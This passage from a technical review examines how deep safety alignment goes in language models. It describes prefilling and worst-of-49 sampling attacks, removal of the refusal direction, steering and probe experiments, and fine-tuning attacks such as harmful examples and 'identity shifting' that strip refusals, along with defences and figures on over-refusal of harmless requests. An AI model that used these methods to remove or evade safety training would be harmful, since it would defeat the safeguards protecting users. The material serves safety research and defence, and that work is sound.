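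A model that fails to recover may still be able to refuse. *Any-Depth Alignment* also describes a defence that changes no weights. At intervals, the software inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and checks whether the model now refuses. With 500 harmful tokens already written, this raised the refusal rate of the ordinary Gemma-2-9B from almost zero to between 79% and 94%, and that of Claude Sonnet 4 to over 95%. (A probe of the activations at the same marker did better still.) The prefilling test therefore measures whether a model recovers while continuing the text normally, which depends on how strongly the text so far favours more of the same as well as on what safety training left in the weights.

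### Leaving the refusal unaided

Huang, Gupta and colleagues introduced the sampling test in 2023 in *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*. For each harmful request, the tester draws one answer at each of 49 settings of the temperature and two related controls. A scoring program picks the most unsafe of the 49, and only that answer counts towards the ASR. Qi and colleagues ran the test on Llama-2-7B-Chat and found an ASR of 54.9% on HEx-PHI and 84.3% on the requests from the original study.

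These are worst-of-49 scores, so they can be high even when harmful answers are rare. If every draw has the same chance p of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − (1 − p)⁴⁹. A p of 1% gives 39%. A score of 54.9% corresponds to a p of about 1.6%, so a model can get this score while giving a safe answer more than 98% of the time. The worst-of-49 score is the relevant one for a patient attacker. It is less useful for comparing less safe models, because doubling p from 5% to 10% only raises the score from 92% to 99%.

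Prefilling and sampling scores are related but can produce different rankings. A single sampled answer is harmful with probability a × b, where a is the chance that it opens with something other than a refusal and b is the chance that the rest is harmful given such an opening. Prefilling sets a to 1 and estimates b, at least for the openings the tester chose, whereas sampling scores depend on both.

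Suppose one model has a = 0.1% and b = 90%, and another has a = 5% and b = 10%. Prefilling gives ASRs of 90% and 10%, so the second model's alignment looks far deeper. Over 49 draws, the ASRs are about 4% and 22%, so the first model looks better. Both results are correct, because the first model seldom slips but rarely recovers when it does, while the second slips more often but usually recovers.

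Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sampled four newer but still small chat models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered 876 harmful requests 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A language model labelled every answer as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests had answers with different labels.

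| Model | Refusals | Requests with more than one label | Average stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 78.5% | 18.4% | 0.965 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 27.3% | 0.944 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.5% | 27.7% | 0.938 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.3% | 26.3% | 0.938 |

Stability here is the share of a request's 20 answers that have its most common label. Gemma was the most stable model and refused least often, while Qwen3 refused most often and tied for least stable. A model that complied every time would be perfectly stable, so a sampling test can rank the same models differently depending on whether the tester counts harmful answers or inconsistent ones. With only four models, three of them almost level on stability, either ranking is weak evidence about models in general.

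Raising the temperature increased the number of changes but not compliance, which was lowest at the highest temperature, 1.0. Larsen suggests this may be because the answers became less coherent. Much of the instability was on requests whose harm is debatable. Larsen counted a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of 20 answers had the same label. In a closer look at Llama-3.1, 89% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. A test set with many copyright requests would make a model's alignment look shallower than one about violence would.

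Some of the variation has causes other than the model's probabilities. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most likely token, but between 5% and 12% of requests still got more than one label. Larsen attributes this to small arithmetic differences on the graphics processors and to inconsistent labelling by the judge. A worst-of-49 test is especially vulnerable to such errors because it selects the answer that the scoring program rates worst.

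### Protection concentrated in one decision

*ShallowDefend* applies versions of all three measurements to the same models. A system prompt asks Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to write a short assessment of the user's intent, then an explicit decision to comply or refuse, and then a reply. Reinforcement learning then trains the models to decide correctly in conversations that work up to a harmful request over several turns. A second version of the format also lets the models choose to redirect the user to something safe.

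With two options, the average share of safe answers on five multi-turn benchmarks rose from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen. The divergence between the trained model and the same model given only the prompt was spread over the assessment, peaked around the decision and then faded. So a model can become much safer even when training barely changes the later part of its answer.

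The location of the peak is uncertain because the researchers compared the models on identical text, an answer from the ordinary chat model that contains no decision. "Around the decision" therefore means around the position where the trained model would usually have written one. Overwriting the decision provides better evidence. When the researchers forced it to "refuse", even the untrained models gave only safe replies. When they forced it to "comply", the untrained models' safety collapsed, while the trained models stayed far safer. Training must therefore have affected the reply as well as the choice of label, even though the divergence fades after the decision.

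Using the prompt without the training can produce large divergence with little protection. The prompt made the model differ from the ordinary chat model at every position because the model was now writing in another format. For Llama with three options, the share of safe answers rose from 59.9% to 60.5%. The gain was 6 points for Llama with two options and about 25 points for Qwen with either two or three. A tester who knew only that the probabilities had shifted all along the answer could have predicted very little about the size of these gains.

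Prefilling showed that training had improved Qwen little, but sampling suggested that it had made Qwen's refusals very firm. For prefilling, the researchers fixed the decision as "refuse" and wrote the first k tokens of a harmful reply after it. Training helped Llama a good deal at short prefixes, and the benefit shrank gradually as the prefixes grew. For Qwen the benefit was marginal, and at longer prefixes the trained and untrained models performed about the same. For sampling, the researchers drew 12 answers to each of 104 direct requests, and the trained models of both families almost never chose to comply.

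The sampling result is the weaker of the two because the test was too easy. Even the untrained models produced a harmful answer to at most 9% of the requests in 12 tries, which left little room for training to show an effect. But the samples do give a rough value for b. When the untrained Llama chose "comply", the judge found about two-thirds of its answers harmful, against almost none when it chose "refuse". A low sampling score for that model reflects how rarely it chooses "comply" and is little evidence of what it does afterwards.

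Changes of label were also a poor sign of danger. With three options, 20% to 30% of Qwen's samples differed from its usual decision, but all of these were switches between refusing and redirecting.

### Probable tokens and high-ranking tokens

All the tests so far depend on a token's probability, which can change a lot while its rank among the alternatives changes little. Suppose that, after a harmful opening, a base model gives 90% to a token that continues the harmful answer and 0.1% to one that starts a refusal. Training changes these to 1% and 98%. The KL divergence at that position is about 6.7, which is very large, and the model will nearly always recover in a prefilling test. But the harmful token has only dropped from first place to, at worst, third.

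*Matching Ranks Over Probability Yields Truly Deep Safety Alignment* (ICML 2026) reports something similar in real models. Models trained to recover from harmful openings do refuse straight after one. But tokens that continue the harmful answer remain among their 20 most likely next tokens, and an attacker who can choose among them can still extract harmful content. The paper proposes another form of training, which limits the model's attention to the harmful opening. It improved the average score under the paper's attack by up to 4.7 times across three open-weight models.

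Here the prefilling test and the ranking test disagree within a single family of models, so differences in size or developer can't explain the disagreement. Part of the explanation is that anyone who has the weights can overrule the model's choice of tokens, while a chatbot's users can't. The ranking test also sets a different kind of standard, because a model that has learned how to do something harmful will probably still rank a correct next step fairly high, however unlikely training has made it to take that step. A good prefilling result is therefore evidence of what the model will write if nobody interferes after the prefill, even if a poor ranking result suggests that it could still be made to write something harmful.

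## Depth in the activations: probing and intervention tests

A representation test examines a model's activations, the internal numbers that produce its tokens and probabilities. A language model is a stack of layers, 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and 42 in Gemma-2-9B. For each token, the network holds a list of several thousand numbers, and each layer adds to those numbers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model turns the latest token's list into probabilities for the next token. Each list is a point in a space with one dimension per number, and a direction in that space is a pattern of increases and decreases across the numbers.

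The claim that a model represents safety "deeply" or "robustly" can mean three things, none of which guarantees either of the others. It can mean that harm is readable from the activations, which researchers test with a probe. It can mean that refusal survives an intervention that removes or disturbs part of the activations. It can also mean that refusal depends on many layers and components instead of a few.

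### The refusal direction and its removal

The standard intervention comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They ran chat models on harmful and harmless requests, averaged the activations h for each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

r = mean h (harmful) − mean h (harmless)

Dividing r by its length gives the refusal direction r̂. To remove it, they subtracted from every activation the part that lies along r̂:

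h′ = h − (h · r̂) r̂

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Two harmful requests give (4, 5) and (6, 7), and two harmless ones give (1, 3) and (3, 1). The averages are (5, 6) and (2, 2), and their difference is r = (3, 4). Dividing r by its length, 5, gives r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). The request at (6, 7) has a component of 6 × 0.6 + 7 × 0.8 = 9.2 along r̂. Subtracting 9.2 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.48, −0.36), which has no component along r̂.

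A probe could use the same direction without changing the activations. The harmful requests have components of 6.4 and 9.2 along it and the harmless ones 3.0 and 2.6, so a cutoff of 5.3 sorts all four correctly. Probing shows that the information is present, and removing it tests whether the model needs it to refuse.

The chat models that Arditi and colleagues tested refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests before r was removed and largely stopped refusing afterwards. Adding r to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests.

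Researchers choose the direction by how its removal affects the start of the answer. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025), which follows the same procedure, computes a candidate at each layer and keeps the one whose removal most reduces a refusal score. That score compares the probabilities of refusal words and other tokens at the first position of the answer. Prefilling bypasses the same position. If removal and prefilling tests ranked models alike, some of the agreement could arise because both tests depend on that position.

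Complete removal is also too strong a test to rank most models. If ordinary chat models all lose nearly all their refusals, the test can distinguish only models trained specifically to withstand the removal. Smaller disturbances, such as limited changes to the activations or input embeddings, leave more room for models to differ.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, studied a graded disturbance of this kind. They pushed six models along directions for traits such as sycophancy and openness, and measured how fast the ASR changed with the strength of the push. They also computed each direction's cosine similarity with the refusal direction, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Under a simple prompt attack, the correlation between the two measurements was between −0.92 and −0.95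 in five models, so directions that pointed away from refusal raised the ASR fastest. In the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, the correlation was 0.15.

These strong correlations are across directions within one model, so they help predict which disturbances will hurt that model but can't rank models by robustness. The slope of the relationship might allow such a ranking, and it was about five times greater in Qwen2.5-32B than in Llama-2-7B. But the disturbances also differed in length between models, so the slope isn't a clean measure of fragility.

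### What a probe measures

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a cutoff, using weights fitted to examples labelled for some property. If the probe is accurate on new examples, the activations encode that property linearly, as *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (2025) puts it. This does not show that the model uses the property when generating text.

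*Any-Depth Alignment* shows how far a probe's detection of harmful answers can diverge from a model's refusals. The software inserts an assistant marker partway through an answer, and the probe reads the activations at that marker. The probe was trained on examples from the first 500 tokens of each answer, but it flagged nearly 100% of harmful answers at lengths up to 2,500 tokens, long after the models had almost stopped refusing. In a small DeepSeek model, inserting the marker often failed to restore refusals, but the probe still flagged nearly all harmful answers.

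The signal grew clearer in longer answers only when the probe read at the marker. At the last token of the answer itself, harmful and harmless text became harder to separate as answers got longer, so a tester who read only that token might conclude that the signal had faded.

The probe and the refusal rate also gave different results after fine-tuning. After *Any-Depth Alignment* trained Gemma-2-9B on harmless instructions for 1,000 steps, the probe still flagged over 99% of answers with 100 harmful tokens. In the version of Gemma trained to recover from harmful openings, 50 steps of the same kind of training cut the refusal rate from 90% to 10%. Training on harmful data affected the probe more, lowering the share it flagged to about 90%.

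Some of this accuracy may come from writing style. The harmful training texts and the harmful openings in the test came from a GPT model that the researchers had deliberately misaligned, while the harmless training texts came from other sources. But the probe also caught answers that the tested models wrote themselves under four jailbreaks, cutting Gemma's ASR from over 50% to 2%, so style can't be the whole explanation. Running the probe on harmless answers from the misaligned GPT would show how much style contributes.

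Other probes have done much worse on unfamiliar data. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes for harmful requests were over 98% accurate on data like their training data, but lost between 15 and 99 percentage points on other datasets. A ranking of models by probe accuracy could therefore change with the dataset, and on familiar data the models' accuracies would barely differ.

Even a probe that really detects harm may not be measuring safety training. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) fitted probes for harmful requests to base models in four families, then used them on a chat model and a reasoning model descended from each. The probes worked about as well on the descendants, although the direction had rotated by up to 35 degrees. Much of the readable information must therefore predate the safety training. *Any-Depth Alignment* calls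 the signal "innate safety", but knowledge of what harmful text looks like would be a better description. (The transferred probes were also imperfect, flagging 29% to 42% of harmless requests that merely sounded harmful.)

### Registering harm and complying anyway

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, offer an explanation for the gap between probes and behaviour. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the short marker that follows it. Activations at the end of the request clustered by whether the request was harmful, even if the model went on to comply, while those at the end of the marker clustered by whether the model would refuse. In Llama-2, the directions computed at the two positions had a cosine similarity of about 0.1.

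Pushing a model's activations along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes the model refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues looked for a test that would separate their effects. They followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". When the request was harmless, pushing along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

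When Zhao and colleagues posted about the paper on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that answering "No" to a question isn't a refusal. The researchers replied that "refusal direction" was mainly a functional label and suggested that the direction may work by eliciting words that express refusal. If so, removing the direction tests how a model starts an answer more than whether it has a general disposition to decline.

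Jailbreaks can exploit the separation in different ways. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B are close together around layer 12 and nearly at right angles in late layers. They then measured three kinds of successful attack at layer 27. Role-play left the harmfulness signal active but suppressed the refusal signal, rewriting the request did the reverse, and disguising the request as code suppressed both. The model complied with the rewritten requests even though the refusal direction was active, which is hard to reconcile with any simple account.

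Once the model was writing its answer, the harmfulness signal returned strongly for role-play and rewriting, and more weakly for code. Chua and colleagues took each reading at the token where the signal peaked, so the result shows that the signal appears at some point but not whether it lasts.

If the separation between the recognition and refusal directions helps jailbreaks succeed, reducing it should make the model more resistant. Chua and colleagues trained Llama to activate both directions together on harmful requests, and the average ASR over four attacks fell from 43.0% to 9.2%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data lowered it to 15.7%, but that model refused 23.9% of a set of harmless requests, compared with 3.5% for the coupled model. Training on about 160 harmful examples was enough to undo the coupling, so it gave little protection against changes to the weights.

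The separation can also make a model's safety uneven. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studied a multilingual model in which the change in activations that accompanies refusal was nearly at right angles to the harm direction at every layer. The model detected harm in much the same way across languages but refused more often in some than in others. Measuring only probe accuracy would have missed most of that difference.

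Models can also differ internally when they behave alike. Yang, Yan and colleagues (*DANGERLENS*, 2026) took pairs of Qwen1.5 models, trained one of each pair on 1,000 harmful examples, and then gave both the same safety training. Both then had an ASR near zero. The researchers translated the models' activations into lists of the 20 words each activation most favoured, and a judge that didn't know which model was which counted the words naming harmful goals or methods. In the 4-billion-parameter pair, the previously exposed model averaged about one more such word in every ten lists (0.106 per list). When both models then received identical harmful training, the exposed one lost its safety faster at first.

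The difference in word counts is small, and the early exposure could have caused both that difference and the loss of safety without one affecting the other. The direction of the result matters more here. *Any-Depth Alignment* treats readable harm as a sign of strong underlying alignment, but in *DANGERLENS* the model with more readable harmful content was more fragile. The first method detects a judgment that text is harmful, while the second detects the means of causing harm. Testers have to say which of these a probe detects before they can count a high score for or against depth.

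### Concentrated or spread out

Spreading refusal over more of a model's components seems to make it less vulnerable to damage in a few of them, but refusal could still depend on a single direction in the activations. If ten layers each add to that direction, removing it would cancel the contributions of all ten.

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, tried to locate refusal by transplanting weights from safety-trained models into matching models without that training. Transplanting all the MLPs produced at least 2.7 times as many refusals as transplanting all the attention weights. When they added MLPs in blocks of four layers, layers 8 to 11 increased refusals most in all six searches. This is some evidence that refusal is concentrated in those layers, but the blocks' effects didn't simply add up, and in five of the six searches adding another block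 sometimes reduced refusals. Most of the comparisons used 30 harmful requests, all chosen because the safety-trained model refused them and the other complied, so they can't show how much of a model's overall safety depends on any one part of it.

### Internal spread and attack success in the same models

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) measured both internal spread and ASR in nine models. They made these by training the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways: plain fine-tuning, reasoning-augmented fine-tuning (on examples that first explain why a request is safe or harmful) and ORPO, a form of preference optimisation. Comparing methods within one base model rules out size and pre-training as explanations for any differences. The training data still differed, with 20,000 prompts for fine-tuning and 11,179 for preference optimisation.

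The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on two sets of harmful requests, most of them disguised, and the share of tricky but harmless requests that each model refused.

| Base model | Training | ASR, WildJailbreak | ASR, StrongREJECT | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | plain | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama | reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| Llama | preference | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
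| Gemma | plain | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemma | reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemma | preference | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen | plain | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| Qwen | reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| Qwen | preference | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

Preference optimisation had the lowest attack success rate (ASR) in all six comparisons, though its lead over reasoning on Qwen's StrongREJECT score is within the margin of error. Reasoning helped a great deal on StrongREJECT for Llama and Gemma but much less on WildJailbreak. According to a summary in the paper's appendix, reasoning reduced ASR the most, but these figures contradict that.

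Nguyen and colleagues then measured how widely the refusal signal was spread across layers. At every layer, they computed r and divided its length by the average size of the activations there. In Llama and Qwen, this ratio peaked in a band of layers past the middle after plain fine-tuning or preference optimisation. After reasoning-augmented training, it rose gradually through the network, so by this measure that training spread the signal most. The pattern in Gemma was less clear, and its refusal signal after preference optimisation was unusually large in late layers.

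In a separate measurement, the researchers replaced a single component's activation on a harmful request with its activation on a harmless one and recorded how far the balance between refusal and compliance moved. An effect of 1 means that this swap alone moved the balance all the way to the harmless case. In Llama, reasoning-augmented training now looked highly concentrated, with an effect of 0.90 for one MLP in layer 31, while preference optimisation gave a diffuse pattern. In Gemma, plain fine-tuning and preference optimisation both gave fairly uniform effects, between 0.24 and 0.47, while reasoning-augmented training gave uneven ones. The researchers swapped components only in the five most influential layers, so the uniformity they found applies to those layers and not to the whole network.

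Nguyen and colleagues pushed the models' activations toward refusal to see how easily they could correct the models. They compared layers where the refusal signal was largest with layers where swapping activations had the most effect. For Gemma with reasoning, the push cut the ASR from 36.0% to 17.2% at the large-signal layers, but only from 38.0% to 32.8% at the layers chosen by swapping, and accuracy on exam questions barely changed. For Qwen with plain fine-tuning, pushing at the large-signal layers cut the ASR from 32.8% to 5.6% but also cut exam accuracy from 59.0% to 30.0%. Llama with plain fine-tuning lost all its exam accuracy at half that strength. Pushing a single attention head achieved little in Gemma and made Llama produce repetitive nonsense.

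A model that is easy to push toward refusal may be just as easy to push away from it, so success in these experiments isn't evidence of depth. Nguyen and colleagues pushed two models away from refusal to reduce their refusals of harmless requests. The attack success rate rose from 3.2% to 4.0% for Gemma with preference optimisation and from 31.2% to 39.6% for Qwen with plain fine-tuning. The rise was smaller for the model that started with the lower rate, but two models with different architectures are hardly enough for a ranking.

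Nguyen and colleagues conclude that developers must trade off three goals: refusal that doesn't depend on a few components, safety they can strengthen without losing capability, and behaviour they can correct with small local edits. None of the three training methods achieved all three. Part of the conflict follows from the definitions, because editing one component can't achieve much if many contribute equally. The researchers also count Gemma's over-refusal after preference optimisation as a failure to keep safety separate from capability, although pushing that model toward refusal left its exam accuracy intact.

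Nguyen and colleagues also argue that a model's internal structure predicts which attacks will work. After plain fine-tuning, role-play succeeded against Llama 65% of the time, which they attribute to Llama's reliance on attention heads. But Gemma was nearly as vulnerable to similar attacks, despite its more uniform structure. They used only 60 requests per type of attack and proposed their explanation after seeing the results, so it is a hypothesis to test on other models.

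In Llama and Qwen, reasoning ranks first for spread across layers, but preference optimisation has the lowest attack success rate (ASR). Spread across components matches the ASR better in Llama, but not in Gemma, where plain fine-tuning and preference optimisation both look uniform despite ASRs of 44.2% and 3.4%, respectively, on WildJailbreak. Neither kind of spread would have reliably predicted which model resists jailbreaks.

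One likely reason is that the measurements used different requests. Nguyen and colleagues measured spread on openly harmful requests, which show how the network produces a refusal when it does refuse. The ASR comes mostly from disguised requests, where the result depends mainly on whether refusal starts at all. Involving every layer in refusal doesn't help if a role-play never triggers it. Spread could matter more when someone damages the refusal mechanism, for instance by fine-tuning, but Nguyen and colleagues didn't test the nine models that way.

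## Depth in the weights: fine-tuning as a test and as an outcome

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new data, so it can change the very weights that produce refusal. Depth in the weights is the amount of training it takes to remove refusal. For training data D and a threshold τ,

depth(D, τ) = the smallest number of training steps on D after which the ASR is at least τ.

Most studies fix the amount of training and report the attack success rate at the end instead of looking for the threshold. This can reverse the ranking of two models. One model may lose a third of its refusals in the first few steps and then stabilise, while another loses none for 100 steps and nearly all of them by step 200.

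The choice of data matters at least as much as the number of steps. Fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with compliant answers deliberately tests how much damage the safety training can withstand. Ordinary customers fine-tune on harmless data to adapt a model to their work, and any loss of safety is a side effect. Developers would like to predict that loss, preferably with a test that takes fewer resources. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports the side effect in Llama-2 and Mistral models trained on maths problems, film-review sentiment and code, and a larger loss of safety when harmful examples were mixed in.

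A single model can have very different depths for harmful and benign data. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, its ASR rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. With τ at 50%, its depth for this data is three or four steps. When they trained it on Samsum, a set of chat conversations with summaries, the ASR was only 25.5% after more than 600 steps.

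### Why so few steps are enough

Fine-tuning raises the probability of each token in the example answers. If the model gives a token probability p, the loss for that token is −ln p, and training pushes the token's score up in proportion to 1 − p. Suppose a safety-trained model gives the first token of a harmful answer a probability of 0.1%, and a typical later token 90% once the answer is under way. The losses are 6.9 and 0.11, and training pushes the first token's score up about ten times as strongly.

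Qi and colleagues measured this pattern in Llama-2. Losses and gradients were much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones. After a few steps of fine-tuning, the model differed from the original mostly at those early positions, which is also where safety training had most of its effect.

Harmless training also produced its largest gradients on the opening tokens, but for a different reason. Chat models learn to begin ordinary answers with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the answers in a summarising dataset begin directly with the summary. The model therefore gives the first token of these answers a low probability, and training changes its predictions there sharply. Qi and colleagues hypothesise that these large early updates also disturb the refusal openings. The timing is consistent with this, since on Samsum the ASR reached 22.1% in the first ten steps, most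 of the way to its final value. But large gradients at a position don't prove that the change there caused the loss of safety.

### Restraining the first tokens

A more direct test is to hold the opening tokens in place during fine-tuning and see whether safety survives. Qi and colleagues designed a training objective that multiplies the ordinary gradient for each token by a weight,

wₜ = 2σ(βₜ ln[P₀(yₜ) / P(yₜ)]), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

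P₀ is the original model's probability for the token yₜ, P is the current model's, and βₜ sets how strict the restraint is at position t. At the start the two probabilities are equal and the weight is 1, so training proceeds as usual. As a token becomes more likely than it was originally, the weight shrinks. Once training has made a token ten times as likely, the weight is about 0.02 with β = 2, the value for tokens two to five, and 0.89 with β = 0.1, the value after the fifth token. (The first token gets 0.5, which gives a weight of 0.48.)

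Because the weight starts at 1, a large first step could break the safety training before the restraint has any effect. Qi and colleagues therefore also raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps, and tested this slow start separately. The table gives the ASR of Llama-2-7B-Chat after fine-tuning. "Identity shifting" trains the model to describe itself as an absolutely obedient assistant, without using any harmful answers.

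| Training data | Ordinary training | Slow start only | Restraint only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| identity shifting | 79.5% | 44.8% | 69.6% | 8.1% |
| chat summaries (Samsum) | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| maths problems (GSM8K) | 3.3% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% |

When the model was fine-tuned on harmful examples, the restraint alone cut the ASR from 88.9% to 29.1%. The slow start did nothing by itself, but adding it to the restraint brought the ASR down to 4.6%. Restraining every token worked less well. A weak restraint left the ASR at 86.2%, and a strong one held it at 0.5% but stopped the model from learning, with accuracy on the maths problems at 2.1% instead of about 40%. Protecting five tokens prevented most of the damage, which is good evidence for the common-cause reading of shallow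 alignment.

The results for fine-tuning on harmless data support the constrained objective less strongly. Qi and colleagues write that the improvement comes mostly from the objective rather than the learning-rate warmup, but on Samsum the warmup accounted for nearly all of the improvement and the objective alone for almost none. On the database queries, either was enough by itself. A 20-point loss that disappears when the learning rate is changed for ten steps reflects the training procedure as much as the model.

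We can't rank models from these results. Qi and colleagues tested only one other model, Gemma-7B. Ordinary training on harmful examples broke both models to a similar degree (88.9% for Llama, 81.6% for Gemma), while training on Samsum, which is harmless, raised the ASR to 23.4% for Llama and left Gemma at 2.0%. The training setup could explain much of the Samsum gap, because they trained Gemma with a learning rate a quarter of Llama's, and the slow start alone would have brought Llama down to 3.8%.

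The restraint is also part of the fine-tuning procedure, so a company can impose it on customers who train through its interface, but someone who has downloaded the weights can leave it out. It preserves the opening tokens without adding protection further into the answer, so there is little reason to expect better results under prefilling. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) applied a prefilling test to versions of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned in five ways, four of them designed to protect or restore safety. The lowest attack success rate was 63.0%.

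### Equal damage by different routes

If all fine-tuning attacks changed a model's internals in the same way, one fine-tuning test could represent the rest. In *No Two Devils Alike*, Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) compared two attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat, fine-tuning on harmful examples and identity shifting, with ten training examples for each. They chose versions of the attacked models that were about equally harmful, scoring around 4.5 on a five-point scale, and examined three stages of refusal: recognising that a request is harmful, opening with a refusal, and completing the refusal safely.

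The two attacks differed in their effects at the recognition stage. Leong and colleagues fitted probes for harmfulness to the original model and applied them to the attacked ones. After identity shifting, the probes worked about as well as before in every layer. After training on harmful examples, they still worked in the middle layers but lost accuracy sharply beyond layer 19 of 32. The model still represented harmfulness, but the signal no longer carried through to the upper layers.

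Both attacks made refusal openings less likely and compliant ones more likely, with the last layer contributing most to the shift. But fine-tuning on harmful examples lowered the scores of refusal words about twice as much as identity shifting did (7.0 on average against 3.9), partly by changing the MLPs in layers 18 to 23. Identity shifting largely preserved the MLPs' contribution to refusal words before the last layer, and worked mainly by raising the scores of compliant openings above those of refusals.

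For the third stage, Leong and colleagues supplied the beginning of a refusal that the original model had written and let the attacked model continue. With 50 tokens of refusal in place, the attacked models still produced unsafe answers about half as often as with no prefix. If fine-tuning had damaged only the opening, the prefix should have restored safety, as refusal prefixes nearly did even for Qi and colleagues' base models. Identity shifting did more damage here than harmful examples. The two studies used different requests and judges, so their percentages aren't comparable, but harmful fine-tuning evidently changes more than the first few tokens, and it seems to teach a model to comply even after it has started to refuse.

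These findings concern one model from 2023, and they conflict with the restraint experiment less than they might seem to. Restraining the opening tokens, combined with the slow start, kept the attack success rate below 10% for both attacks. Two attacks can start damaging the answer at the same position but act through different layers. *No, of Course I Can!* (2025) is a stronger counterexample. It describes a fine-tuning attack that keeps the refusal opening and changes what follows, so protecting the first tokens doesn't prevent it.

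Models may therefore rank differently on different fine-tuning tests. For example, a developer who strengthened the passage of the harmfulness signal through the upper layers might make fine-tuning on harmful examples less effective without weakening identity shifting.

### What harmless training disturbs

Fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples can severely damage the safety training of some models. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, started from safety-trained models with an ASR of about zero on HEx-PHI. After fine-tuning, the ASR was 59.6% or 85.7%, depending on which data the earlier safety training had used. An ordinary safety test would have given both models a perfect score beforehand. In a parallel experiment, accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%, so the models hadn't stopped working altogether.

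Guo and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on harmless data disrupts the link between recognising harm and refusing. They converted the activations at each layer into scores for refusal words and compliance words. In the fine-tuned model, the refusal scores still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance scores rose earlier and ended higher. Swapping activations between the models before and after fine-tuning suggested that the outcome changed in the final layers. A few safety examples restored refusal, and supplying the opening words of a refusal cut the attack success rate by 50% without any training.

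*Any-Depth Alignment* also found that fine-tuning on harmless data hardly affected a probe's detection of harm but quickly weakened a recovery-trained model's refusals. If models still recognize harm whether or not they keep refusing, then measuring recognition before fine-tuning probably won't show which models will keep refusing.

Guo and colleagues also measured sharpness, or how strongly the probability of a refusal responds to a small change in the weights. Low sharpness did not guarantee robustness. Safety training lowered it about a hundredfold in most layers, but the models still failed after fine-tuning on 100 examples. That fine-tuning raised sharpness in one part of the final layer 11.2-fold for refusals, compared with 1.2-fold for science answers.

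Some of this follows from how Guo and colleagues defined sharpness. They computed it from the gradient of a refusal's log-probability, which shrinks towards zero as the refusal becomes certain. Any successful safety training will therefore look flat, and any loss of refusal will tend to look like renewed sharpness. The definition can't explain everything, because sharpness kept falling in the middle layers while it rose in the last ones. But sharpness is of limited use as a forecast, because the telling change appears only after fine-tuning, when a tester could measure the ASR directly.

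The timing of the damage also varies. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless examples from Dolly, a set of general instructions. They tracked how far the weights moved in a "danger direction", the difference between the original weights and those of a copy trained on harmful data. Most of the movement came early, when a safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. Then the movement slowed and the score dropped below 1. In Qi and colleagues' Llama-2, most of the loss of safety came in the first ten steps. The studies differ in model, data, training method and safety measure, so the cause of the contrast is unclear. But if a model seems unharmed after a short fine-tuning run, that is poor evidence about what a longer run would do.

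### Predicting which data will do damage

Researchers have had some success in predicting which harmless examples will damage safety when a model is trained on them. Wang and colleagues score an example by how much more a single training step on it would move the weights in the danger direction than in a corresponding safety direction. The scores carried over between models of different sizes and designs. *DataShield* (2026) instead measures how far an example shifts activations along a direction associated with compliance. Training on the 1,000 examples with the highest scores damaged safety most in nearly all its comparisons, while training on the 1,000 with the lowest left models safer than before.

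The criterion for choosing examples seems to matter. Guo and colleagues sorted harmless examples by how strongly their gradients conflicted with safety, and found that the most conflicting, the least conflicting and a random selection did comparable damage.

These scores rank training data for a given model, but a company choosing a model to customise needs a ranking of models for given training data.

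### The share of safety kept in the weights

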